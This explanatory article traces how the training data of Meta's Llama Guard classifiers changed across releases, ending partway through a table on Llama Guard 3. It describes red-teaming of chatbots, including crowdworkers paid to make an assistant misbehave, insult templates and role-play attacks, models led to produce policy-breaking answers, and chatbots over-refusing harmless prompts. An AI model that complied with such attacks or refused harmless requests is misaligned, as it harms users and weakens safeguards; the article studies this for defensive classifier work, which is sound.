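# How Llama Guard's Training Data Changed from the First Release to Llama Guard 4

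## Guard models and the parts of a training example

Llama Guard is Meta's family of guard models, which are language models that classify messages between people and chatbots as safe or unsafe. Meta released the first in December 2023 and the fourth generation in April 2025, both with open weights, so anyone can download, run and further train them. A guard model reads a conversation, compares it with a written list of hazards (the policy) and returns a verdict. Meta made each Llama Guard by training one of its general-purpose Llama models on example conversations labelled with the right verdicts. People wrote and labelled some of this material and language models produced the rest, in a mixture that changed from release to release.

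### Before and after the chatbot

The user's message, whether text alone or text with images, is the prompt, and the chatbot's answer is the response. An operator can use a guard model to check the prompt before the chatbot receives it, the response before the user sees it, or both. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends filtering all inputs and outputs, and warns that no single guardrail prevents every risk. The guard model only gives a verdict, and the operator decides whether to block the message, show a stock refusal or do something else. Guard models can also flag messages wrongly, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for one of the third-generation models, acknowledges that adding the guard may lead a system to refuse more harmless prompts.

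Websites had classifiers for moderating posts long before Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced the first model, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that those tools fit chatbots badly because none distinguished between what a user asks and what a chatbot answers, each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could call them over the internet but could not retrain them. Their example of the first problem is a safe prompt asking how to buy a tiger in America, followed by an unsafe response that suggests stealing one from the zoo.

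Llama Guard therefore treats the two checks as separate tasks, though one model performs both. Its input text contains the policy, the conversation, and instructions on whose message to check and how to answer. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama Guard 4, the operator must leave out the chatbot's response when checking a prompt. When checking a response, the operator keeps the prompt because it supplies context. In a long conversation, the verdict covers only the last message from the side being checked. Operators can also rewrite the policy to suit their product, and Inan and colleagues reported success with policies that were not in the model's training data.

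The first line of the output is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2".

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. In the first release, the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" were single tokens, so Inan and colleagues could use the probability of the first token as a score. Meta describes the same procedure for Llama Guard 3, where the score is the probability of "unsafe" and the operator flags messages that score above a chosen threshold. If the score is 0.3, the model will most likely print "safe", but a homework service for children with a threshold of 0.2 would still block the message. An operator who wants a score for a single hazard can include only that category in the policy.

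### One example, taken apart

A training example is one case of this task with the correct answer included. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how to walk out of a bakery with a cake without paying. The chatbot declines and adds that some bakeries sell yesterday's cakes at half price. The policy is the list of categories that Meta published with Llama Guard 3, which includes theft under Non-Violent Crimes (S2). The correct labels are "unsafe, S2" for the prompt and "safe" for the response. A person or a model could have supplied any of these parts.

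| Part | In the bakery example | If a person supplies it | If a model supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question about the cake | A user or a hired writer types it | A model invents a request on instruction |
| Response | The refusal and the tip about old cakes | A writer composes it in the role of a chatbot | A chatbot answers the prompt |
| Policy | The category list with its descriptions | Staff draft the descriptions | A model drafts or rewords them |
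| Label | "Unsafe, S2" for the prompt, "safe" for the response | An annotator reads the text and decides | A model reads the text and decides |

The label depends on the policy. If an operator removes S2 from the list, the correct label for the bakery prompt becomes "safe", even though the conversation is the same. Inan and colleagues wanted this behaviour because an operator who removes a category expects the guard model to stop enforcing it.

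"Synthetic data" means training material that a model produced. The term alone is not much use here because it doesn't specify which part of a training example the model produced, and the consequences differ a good deal depending on the part.

A deployed guard model judges responses written by chatbots, so a model-written response in its training data is the same kind of text, while one written by a person would be an imitation. It matters which model wrote the training responses and how that model behaved. A chatbot that refuses nearly everything yields few unsafe responses to train on, and an old chatbot's answers may not resemble those of the chatbot that the guard later protects.

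With prompts the relation is reversed, because a model-written prompt stands in for one from a real user. Real users misspell words, hint at what they want and change the subject. A model told to write harmful requests may write tidier and more explicit ones, and a guard trained on those could do worse on real users' prompts. But a model can write thousands of prompts about a rare hazard that hardly any users have raised yet, which is a strong practical reason for using one.

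When a model instead of a person labels a training example, the guard learns to reproduce that model's reading of the policy, including its mistakes. Human labels contain mistakes too, and annotators disagree. ToxicChat, a public test set that Inan and colleagues used, required at least three annotators to agree on a label. But human labels give the guard a source of correction from outside its own model family.

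"Human-annotated" means that people labelled the text, regardless of who or what wrote it, so a data set can be both human-annotated and partly synthetic. This was true of the data for the first Llama Guard, for which people wrote the prompts, a Llama model generated the responses, and Meta's own staff supplied the labels. For Llama Guard 3, Meta reports collecting "additional human and synthetically generated data", which is ambiguous because "human" could refer to the prompts, the labels or both.

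### The releases

Meta makes a guard model by taking a base model already trained on a very large body of text and training it further on a much smaller set of examples, a process called fine-tuning. The base model has changed with each generation of Llama.

| Guard model | Release | Parameters | Base model | Hazard categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | December 2023 | 7 billion | Llama 2 7B | 6 |
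| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 8B | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 13, plus code interpreter abuse |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | September 2024 | 1 billion | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | September 2024 | about 1 billion, compressed to 4-bit numbers | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3-11B-Vision | September 2024 | 11 billion | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 13 |
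| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 12 billion | Cut down from Llama 4 Scout | 13, plus code interpreter abuse |

The date and category count for Llama Guard 2 come from the hosting company Featherless's page *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024). The July date for Llama Guard 3-8B comes from the software directory There's An AI For That. The three September 2024 models came out with Llama 3.2. Llama Guard 4 appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025), which also hosts the model.

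The number of categories grew from six to eleven when Meta adopted the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and then to thirteen. Meta itself added code interpreter abuse, which covers attempts to misuse a tool that lets a chatbot run programs, for example to attack the machine they run on. In Llama Guard 4, this category applies only to text. The number of categories is a poor measure of how strict a guard model is, because categories vary in breadth. The first release's Criminal Planning category covered crimes as different as arson and kidnapping, which the later taxonomy places under separate headings.

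Llama Guard 4 is built from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of Scout's layers contain several parallel sub-networks ("experts"), and a router selects among them for each token. According to NVIDIA's published description, Meta removed the router and all sixteen routed experts from each of these layers, kept the one expert that every token passes through, and trained what remained as a guard model. Meta offers Llama Guard 4 as a replacement for Llama Guard 3-8B and the Vision model, but still sees a use for the 1B model on small devices.

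As of 5 December 2026, a search finds no later guard model from Meta, including under Muse, the name of its newer models. Meta's model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (August 2026) strongly recommends adding guardrails and reports testing the model with filters on prompts and responses, but it names no filter, and the released files include none. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026) describes extra safety training of the larger chatbot itself. The menu on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* product page lists no Muse guard, and its safety links still lead to the Llama tools. Those tools include Prompt Guard, a separate line of small classifiers that, as Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* explains, detect attacks on prompts, such as hidden instructions and attempts to switch off a chatbot's safety training.

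### Measuring a guard model

In a hypothetical set of 100 labeled conversations, 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe. A guard model flags 18 of the unsafe ones and 6 of the safe ones, for a total of 24.

Recall is the share of unsafe examples that the model flags, here 18 out of 20, or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of safe examples that it wrongly flags, 6 out of 80, or 0.075. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 18 out of 24, or 0.75. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean:

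F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so F1 is hard to inflate by raising only one of them. A useless guard that flagged all 100 conversations would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. Their ordinary average is 0.60, but the F1 is only 0.33.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. If the operator raises it so that the guard flags 14 unsafe conversations and 2 safe ones, the false positive rate falls to 0.025, recall to 0.70 and F1 to 0.78, even though the model is the same. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on a single threshold. To compute it, a tester plots precision against recall at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. AUPRC is 1 for a guard that scores every unsafe example above every safe one, and roughly the share of unsafe examples, here 0.20, for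 a guard that assigns scores at random. The calculation needs a score for each example, which is presumably why Meta gives no AUPRC for OpenAI's GPT-4, which it used for comparison.

F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe examples in the test. If the first guard is tested on the same 20 unsafe conversations but the number of safe ones rises to 800, with recall and the false positive rate unchanged, it raises 60 false alarms and makes 18 correct flags, and F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.37. This proportion varies between published tests. On English responses, Meta reports a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040 for Llama Guard 3-8B, which gives an F1 of 0.939. These figures imply that about 43 per cent of the test responses were unsafe. Most chatbots surely produce a far smaller share of unsafe responses, so F1 would be lower in ordinary use at the same recall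 and false positive rate.

All these measures treat the test labels as correct. A recall of 0.90 on the imagined conversations means that the guard agreed with the labeller on 18 of the 20 that the labeller had marked unsafe. The figure measures agreement with the labeller, whether that was a person or a model. If a model labelled the test set, a guard trained on the same model's labels could score well while repeating its errors.

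## The first training set: human labels on answers written by models

The training set for the first Llama Guard began with conversations that Anthropic published in 2022. Inan and colleagues kept only the opening message of each conversation they used.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic had collected the conversations by red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) that the attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. They produced 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022.

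Each worker chatted with an AI assistant under instructions to "make the AI behave badly". Anthropic gave workers a few sample topics, asked them to be creative and keep to one topic per conversation, and discouraged obvious swearing. After every message, the assistant offered two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one, though Anthropic did not define "harmful". The conversation then continued from there, usually for no more than four turns.

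The people who wrote these prompts were paid to attack a model, so their requests may not resemble those of users who actually want what they ask for. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, changing the target and the term's first letter each time. About 50 workers supplied about 80 per cent of the attacks, so their habits probably shaped most of the prompts that Meta reused.

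The collection also has known gaps. Anthropic told workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting subjects and let them avoid any topic. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that targeted the models' ability to write code. The published data also lacks attacks that ask a model to play a malevolent character, though Anthropic's staff had found in informal tests that these could produce harmful output.

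### New responses and four labels per pair

Meta took the first human message from each conversation and dropped the assistant's response and all later turns. This left a set of single prompts, although Llama Guard accepts longer conversations as input. The data therefore contains no attacks that build up over several messages, each harmless by itself.

Inan and colleagues give no reason for dropping the original responses, but a later audit suggests one. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) labelled about 4,200 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, using the version of each that the crowdworker had judged less harmful. In 44.5 per cent of them the model had failed to perform, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. In another 43.7 per cent the preferred version was still harmful. Only 11.8 per cent contained a proper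 refusal or an explanation of why the subject was harmful. A guard model trained on this text would have had many examples of unsafe responses, but most of its safe examples would have been failed answers.

Meta generated the replacement responses with "one of our internal Llama checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved state of a model during its development. The checkpoint's responses included both refusals and answers that complied with the prompts. According to the first model card, Meta deliberately led its models to give responses that broke the policy. A well-behaved chatbot would otherwise have produced too few unsafe responses, but responses obtained this way may read differently from those in which a chatbot breaks the policy without being led to.

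Meta's in-house red team then read the pairs and recorded four labels for each: whether the prompt was safe or unsafe, the prompt's category, and the same two labels for the response. For the bakery conversation described earlier, the prompt would be "unsafe" under Criminal Planning, which covered theft in the first policy, and the response would be "safe". The team also threw out badly formatted examples.

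Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, the red team had a written policy, parts of which were strict. If a user expressed an intention to harm themselves, any response without links to health resources counted as unsafe, even if it was entirely supportive. Rules like this should make labels more consistent, but Inan and colleagues do not report how often two annotators agreed.

That figure would be useful because people often disagree about this kind of material. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate how far each of 1,000 attacks had succeeded, and compared their ratings with the original attacker's. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is full agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce), was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. Meta's annotators had a better-defined question and may well have agreed more.

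### What the 13,997 pairs contain

The finished set had 13,997 pairs. The annotators marked 6,769 prompts (48 per cent) and 7,447 responses (53 per cent) as unsafe. Inan and colleagues then split the pairs at random in a 3:1 ratio, which leaves about 10,500 for fine-tuning and 3,500 for evaluation. The last column of the table applies the same ratio to the prompts in each category.

| Category | Prompts | Responses | Prompts left for training (estimate) |
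|---|---|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 | 1,310 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 | 210 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 | 2,940 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 | 125 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 | 425 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 96 | 67 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 | 5,420 |
| Total | 13,997 | 13,997 | 10,500 |

Self-harm was the smallest category, with 89 prompts. About 67 of them would have gone into training if the random split had divided every category exactly, but the true number was probably a little lower. Inan and colleagues reported that three commercial classifiers had recalls of 0.80, 0.96 and 0.60 on the self-harm prompts in the test set, which match 20, 24 and 15 out of 25. If the test set held 25 self-harm prompts, 64 remained for training. Anything else Llama Guard could recognise about such prompts had to come from its base model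 or from examples in other categories.

The freedom to avoid upsetting topics is a likely reason for the shortage. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag 1,000 of the attacks by subject, and self-harm was also among the less common tags.

Criminal Planning makes up 58 per cent of the unsafe prompts. This is odd because, under the policy, annotators were to use the category only when a message did not fit any of the other hazards. Crime was certainly a popular subject with the crowdworkers. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten topics by computer, two of the topics were theft and "other illegal activities". But the most frequent tags from Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers were discrimination, hate speech and violence, whereas in Meta's set Criminal Planning outnumbers Violence & Hate by more than two to one. The reviewers tagged whole conversations and Meta's annotators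 saw only the first message, which may explain part of the gap. The rest could come from the way Meta picked its prompts, which Inan and colleagues do not describe.

About half the prompts are safe, which is also surprising because every one came from somebody trying to cause harm. Some crowdworkers didn't try very hard. One of the ten topics that Chehbouni and colleagues found was "irrelevant", and its prompts included a question about whether time flows only forward. Another worker asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. Many attackers presumably also started with something mild and escalated in later turns, which Meta discarded.

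Meta's policy accounts for more of the safe labels, because it had no category for privacy, bullying or dishonesty. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information, and non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, was among their five most common tags. Annotators following the policy would have to mark a request for help with a lie as safe, unless the lie was part of a crime.

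Safe prompts of this kind are useful in training because they resemble unsafe ones, and a guard model that learns to tell the two apart should raise fewer false alarms. But they are a poor sample of ordinary use. Anthropic had also collected conversations in which people asked for help, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that these covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays. Inan and colleagues mention taking only the harmlessness data.

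There are 678 more unsafe responses than unsafe prompts, so at least 678 pairs must combine a safe prompt with an unsafe response, like the question about buying a tiger and the advice to steal one. The real number must be higher if the Llama model refused any of the unsafe prompts. If it had given safe responses to 1,000 of them, for example, 1,678 unsafe responses would have followed safe prompts. These pairs matter because a model can't label them correctly by giving the prompt and the response the same verdict.

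### Conflicting descriptions of the same data

Meta described this data set at least four times, and the descriptions do not match. The least precise is in the launch announcement, *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), which says the model was trained on "a mix of publicly available datasets". This can only be true of the prompts, because Meta produced the responses and labels itself.

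The citations for the prompts also differ, but the prompts came from the same red-teaming project whichever form of the data Meta used. Inan and colleagues credit Ganguli and colleagues. In the card for Llama Guard 3, Meta credits Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' choices between two responses, about 42,000 of them in the main red-teaming set, to train a model that scores responses for harmlessness. Ganguli and colleagues describe the attacks that yielded such choices. Anthropic published both forms of the data in one repository, hh-rlhf, and the Hugging Face employee mishig added a link to it in the first model card in February 2024 (*Update README.md*).

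Meta's three accounts all attribute the responses to Llama models but differ on which ones. The paper mentions one internal Llama checkpoint, the first model card mentions "in-house LLaMA models" in the plural, and the Llama Guard 3 card mentions generations from both Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, four months after Llama Guard. The internal checkpoint could have been an early, unreleased version of Llama 3, or Meta may have included later additions in its description of the English data. The Llama Guard 2 card, reproduced in *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* on Hugging Face, mentions "additional Llama 3 safety data". The second explanation seems more likely because it also accounts for the change from one model to two generations, but Meta has confirmed neither.

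Inan and colleagues name Anthropic's data as the only source of the prompts and mention the in-house red team only as annotators. In the first model card, Meta lists a second source, "redteaming examples that we have collected in house", and puts the total at about 13,000 training examples. These documents don't show which account of the source is correct.

The paper's figures give about 10,500 examples. About 2,500 in-house examples would account for the difference from the card's figure, but Meta gives no count for them. The card may instead refer to the whole set of 13,997, rounded down. The length of the training run doesn't show which explanation is right. Inan and colleagues trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 2 on eight processors and called this about one pass through the data. If each processor handled its own batch of two, the run covered 8,000 examples, which is too few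 for either total, though closer to 10,500.

Meta's accounts also differ on how it separated training from test data. Inan and colleagues report the random 3:1 split, but the Llama Guard 2 card refers to "the Anthropic train-test splits used for creating our internal sets". Bai and colleagues describe a standard split of 95 to 5. A test portion of 5 per cent would have held only four or five self-harm prompts, and no classifier can score a recall of 0.96 on so few. The first release therefore seems to have used the 3:1 split, and Anthropic's split probably came in with later data. With a random split, prompts from a single template can land in both the training and test sets and make the test easier.

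### Who supplied each part

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote most or all of the prompts. If the first model card is right, Meta's red team also wrote some, but the number is unknown. Llama models wrote new responses to the crowdworkers' prompts, replacing all the responses from Anthropic's models. Meta does not say where the responses in its in-house examples came from, if those examples exist.

Meta's staff wrote the policy, drawing on published taxonomies from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The policy does not necessarily reflect Meta's internal rules, according to the first model card. The red team labeled both prompts and responses. During training, Meta varied the list of categories by a mechanical rule and changed some labels to match, without using a model to relabel the examples. All the fine-tuning data was in English.

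In none of Meta's accounts of this first set did a model decide whether a message was safe.

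## Llama Guard 2: new labels and altered policies for old conversations

A conversation's label depends on the policy, so Meta could make new training examples from existing conversations by changing the policy and, where necessary, the label. For the first Llama Guard, it made simple edits to the list of categories. For Llama Guard 2, it adopted a new taxonomy, obtained new labels for the old training set, and had a language model write policies that reversed some of the labels.

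### Dropping and renumbering categories

Inan and colleagues describe two edits to the list. In one, Meta removed a random number of categories that the example did not violate and kept the label. In the other, it removed every category that the example did violate and changed the label to "safe". Meta also shuffled the category numbers between examples and adjusted the codes in the labels. The first release used codes such as "O3", and the bakery prompt from earlier could appear in four forms:

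| Change to the policy | Correct label for the bakery prompt |
|---|---|
| None (Criminal Planning is O3) | Unsafe, O3 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm removed | Unsafe, O3 |
| Criminal Planning removed | Safe |
| Criminal Planning renumbered as O5 | Unsafe, O5 |

Because of the shuffling, the model can't memorise that theft is O3. But only removing the violated categories changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Without that edit, every unsafe example would come with the category it violates, so the model could choose between "safe" and "unsafe" without using the list and need it only to find the code.

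For a later model, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) report in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* that they dropped unviolated categories and shuffled the category numbers, but they don't mention dropping violated categories. They say that dropping unviolated categories lets the model learn to consider only the included ones, but that edit alone could hardly teach it to do so when giving a verdict. They describe their method as similar to the text-only one, so they may also have dropped violated categories without reporting it.

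The second edit can produce wrong labels. If Meta removed Guns & Illegal Weapons from an example about buying a gun illegally, the rule would label the example "safe", even though the purchase should still fall under Criminal Planning, the category for crimes that fit nowhere else. Examples about drug dealing have the same problem.

The edit also treats content as allowed when the category it violates is missing from the policy. That suits an operator who removed the category on purpose, but not one who never thought of the hazard. *ProGuard* (2025), which trains a guard model for text and images, also removes categories at random, but when the violated category is missing, the model must still recognise the risk and suggest a name for it.

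Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that dropping categories can turn an unsafe example into a safe one but never the reverse. The model is therefore not trained on cases where an operator adds a rule.

### Eleven categories in place of six

In the Llama Guard 2 card, reproduced on Hugging Face, Meta writes that it started with the first training set and "obtain[ed] labels" under the 11 new categories, but it does not say who or what produced them. The in-house red team may have labeled the data again, or Meta may have used other annotators or a model.

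A person or a model had to reread the conversations, because no fixed rule converts the old labels into the new ones. For example, the new taxonomy splits the old Criminal Planning category between Violent and Non-Violent Crimes. Examples labelled safe also had to be reread, since the new taxonomy has categories for privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice. A response that recommends a dose of medicine could have been safe under the old policy but unsafe under the new one.

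Other verdicts probably changed from unsafe to safe. A kind response to someone who mentioned self-harm no longer needs links to health resources to count as safe, because the new description covers only responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. Such changes help explain why the first Llama Guard had an F1 of only 0.665 on Meta's relabelled test set, compared with 0.915 for Llama Guard 2.

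The categories come from Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, who designed them for testing chatbots. Two of Inan's co-authors, Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, also worked on that paper. The paper gives detailed exclusions and rules for overlaps only for the seven categories that its benchmark tested. For example, helping someone build a chemical weapon belongs under Indiscriminate Weapons, while encouraging its use is a Violent Crime. It has no such rules for Specialized Advice, Privacy, Intellectual Property or Sexual Content, and Meta's published policy gives each a single sentence, so much depends on the labeller's judgment.

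Meta's wording also differs from the original. Vidgen and colleagues count insults based on age or pregnancy as hate, but Meta's list of protected characteristics includes neither. Every description begins with "Responses that", although Llama Guard 2 also judges prompts. Asking how to walk out with a cake doesn't obviously enable, encourage or endorse theft, so to mark the prompt unsafe, the labeller has to read the policy as covering requests for responses that do.

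### Policies that reverse the label

Meta also prompted Llama 2 70B, a much larger model than the guard, to write alternative policy descriptions that would flip the labels of existing examples. Meta called the results "hard samples" and said they should make the guard more adaptable.

Under Meta's standard description of Non-Violent Crimes, the bakery prompt is "unsafe, S2". If Llama 2 70B rewrote the description to cover only thefts of goods worth more than $500, the label would become "safe", even though the conversation and the category name stayed the same. Conversely, the chatbot's refusal, with its tip about half-price cakes, is safe under the standard policy but would be unsafe under one that also prohibited recommending products after a refusal.

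Training on both versions should teach the guard to read the description rather than rely on the category's name or the conversation's subject. Labels that change from safe to unsafe also give it practice applying added rules, which the first release's training lacked, though Meta does not report how many labels changed in each direction.

The same example could mislead the guard if the rewrite failed. If Llama 2 70B had limited the category to thefts that "cause real loss to the owner", the prompt would still violate the policy, because a stolen cake is a real loss to a baker. The example would still be labeled "safe", and the guard would learn to excuse theft for no reason given in the policy. Even successful flips could teach the guard a bad shortcut. A $500 threshold is unlike anything in Meta's standard policy, so the guard might learn to reverse its usual verdict whenever a policy looks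 odd.

Meta reports no check on whether the rewritten policies flipped the labels. Jiang and colleagues checked their own model-written descriptions and found that they often missed the intended boundary, in part because cautious models tend not to write permissive rules. They generated pairs of descriptions, one meant to be stricter than the other, and ran a classifier with each on the same conversations. If a pair was ordered correctly, the classifier should flag under the strict description nearly all the conversations it flagged under the lenient one. They kept a pair only if the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on that share was above 0.95, which requires at least 59 flagged conversations even with no exceptions (0.05^(1/59) ≈ 0.9505). They inspected 100 of the surviving pairs by hand and found that 85 had the intended order. Ordering two descriptions is a different task from flipping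 one label, but a fair number of Meta's flips may well have failed too.

Later projects addressed both weaknesses. *AdaGuard* (2026) changes permissions, thresholds or exceptions while keeping the interaction fixed, then reassesses each new combination instead of assuming that the verdict has changed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a training set that pairs each image with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it, for a total of 1,908 pairs. Both policies are unfamiliar and written for training, so a model can't infer the answer from how unusual a policy is.

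There is decent evidence that the basic idea works. Jiang and colleagues used a model to generate categories that would make a given conversation safe or unsafe, which is close to what Meta did. When they left these categories out of training, F1 fell from 0.946 to 0.815 on CoSApien, a test with unfamiliar policies. F1 barely changed (0.911 to 0.910) on BeaverTails, whose policy was in the training data.

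They also found that reversing a rule had far more effect than deleting it. Their model flagged 84 per cent of a set of violations under the full policy, about 72 per cent when they removed the relevant category, and about 14 per cent when they replaced that category with a rule allowing the content. The remaining categories may have covered some of the same content, but the gap is large. An operator who wants a guard to permit something should probably say so in the policy rather than just delete the rule against it.

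Llama Guard 2 remained hard to steer towards unusual rules. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the custom policy barred talk of politics and of JP Morgan's competitors. A fuller description that named some of the rival banks raised the "unsafe" score from 0.020 to 0.148, still far below the 0.5 threshold that Meta used in its own tests. This is one anecdote, and neither rule resembles the hazards in Meta's training data.

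### More data than Meta describes

When Meta describes the training set, it mentions only the old examples, their new labels and the flipped policies. But the validation set combines the first release's validation data with "held-out samples from the additional Llama 3 safety data". Researchers normally train on the rest of a dataset when they hold out samples from it, so Llama Guard 2 was probably trained on some of this Llama 3 data too. Meta does not say how much of this data there is or who wrote or labelled it.

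This gap makes Meta's results by category harder to interpret. The table shows the false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses that Llama Guard 2 missed. Meta counted any "unsafe" verdict as a success, even if the category was wrong. The last column lists the old categories that most plausibly supplied examples, with the number of unsafe responses in each before Meta split the data into training and test sets.

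| Category | False negative rate | Likely sources in the first data set |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 0.042 | Criminal Planning (4,292), Violence & Hate (1,909) |
| Privacy | 0.057 | No matching category |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 0.082 | Criminal Planning (4,292), Controlled Substances (581), Guns (222) |
| Intellectual Property | 0.099 | No matching category |
| Hate | 0.190 | Violence & Hate (1,909) |
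| Specialized Advice | 0.192 | No matching category |
| Sexual Content | 0.229 | Sexual Content (347) |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 0.263 | Guns (222) |
| Child Exploitation | 0.267 | Sexual Content (347) |
| Sex Crimes | 0.275 | Sexual Content (347) |
| Self-Harm | 0.277 | Suicide & Self-Harm (96) |

A shortage of data seems at first to explain the high rates. The five categories with the highest rates draw mainly on three old categories, which together held 665 unsafe responses, or 9 per cent of the total. Violent Crimes, which has the lowest rate, could draw on thousands.

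Other results fit this pattern less well. Llama Guard 2 missed few privacy violations, although the first policy had no such category. Examples may have come from the Llama 3 data, or from responses previously marked safe and then relabelled. The model missed hate fairly often despite a large source of examples. The first Llama Guard had also done about as well on responses about controlled substances (recall 0.876) as on Criminal Planning (0.880), despite having less than a seventh as many controlled-substance examples. Some hazards are probably easier to recognise than others, perhaps in the case of drugs because they have names.

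Chance also affects these rates. A rate of 0.277 requires at least 47 test examples, since no smaller number gives that figure when rounded. If there were only 47, with 13 missed, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.42. The order of the last five categories may therefore mean very little, though the gap between self-harm and violent crimes is too wide to dismiss.

The next version, Llama Guard 3, was still weak on self-harm. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), using it to filter responses cut Llama 3's self-harm violations by 31 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for non-violent crimes. Meta had expanded the training data by then, so either self-harm examples were still scarce or the category is difficult for other reasons.

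### Elections and defamation

Meta left two MLCommons categories, elections and defamation, out of Llama Guard 2, reasoning that judging such claims requires current facts and a way to check whether they are true. It advised operators to add other tools, such as a system that looks up relevant documents.

The problem affects the labels as much as the model. Whether "the polls close at eight" is safe depends on the place and the election, and the conversation may specify neither. Meta later defined defamation as statements that are "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation. An annotator would have to look up the claim and check that the person was alive, and the right label could change after the training data was finished.

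Three months later, Meta added both categories to Llama Guard 3. In the 8B model's card, Meta describes the data for new categories only with its ambiguous phrase about human and synthetic data. It does not say how many examples covered elections or defamation, or how anyone checked the facts. Meta repeats the original objection in the card's limitations, warning that both categories may require up-to-date knowledge. It adds the same warning for Intellectual Property, which Llama Guard 2 had covered without one.

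Yet with Llama Guard 3 filtering both prompts and responses, Llama 3's violations in the two categories reportedly fell by 100 per cent. There may have been very few violations to begin with, since filtering prompts alone cut defamation by 86 per cent, which is what removing 6 out of 7 violations would give. Chi and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.967 for defamation and 0.957 for elections, among the highest of their 13 categories.

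A model with no access to current facts can't score that well by checking claims. The unsafe test examples were probably recognisable from their subject or tone, as a lurid accusation against a named politician would be. If so, the guard might also flag true accusations. Testing it on true and false versions of the same claim would show whether it does, but neither set of results separates true claims from false ones.

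MLCommons later moved elections out of its main list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small safety classifier, counts 12 hazards in version 1.0 of the standard, including defamation. It treats elections as an additional hazard and leaves it out of the classifier because the hazard's definition is still unstable.

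## Llama Guard 3: answers and labels supplied by Llama models

Llama Guard 3-8B is the first guard model for which Meta reports using a model to label some of the training text. Llama 3, the chatbot family the guard was meant to protect, did this labelling, and Llama models also wrote many of the responses. Meta describes the process in two paragraphs of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and one paragraph of the model card, but neither gives the number of examples.

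### Building the training set

Meta began with the first Llama Guard's English data, which had probably grown since 2023. In the model card, Meta writes that the newer data, "similar to the English data", consists of conversations with one or more turns. The first release's data had only single prompts with single responses. If "similar" covers the number of turns, Meta had added longer English conversations after the first release.

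Meta expanded this core with prompts and responses for new languages and tools, and with data it had already collected to make Llama 3 itself safer. It also assembled harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, along with responses, so that Llama Guard 3 would raise fewer false alarms.

Ordinary chatbot answers presumably included too few unsafe ones, as in the first release, so Meta generated more by instructing a language model not to refuse.

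That instruction couldn't also serve as a label, because a model told not to refuse may refuse anyway or give a harmless answer. If asked how to walk out of a bakery with a cake without paying, it might explain how to distract the cashier, which is unsafe under S2, or how to ask for a free sample. Each response therefore needed a label based on its content, and Meta used Llama 3 to label them. Meta does not say which size of Llama 3 it used or how it worded the task, though for a later set of image data it named the largest, Llama 3.1 405B.

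Finally, people and Llama 3 both went through the collected samples to clean them.

| Material | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
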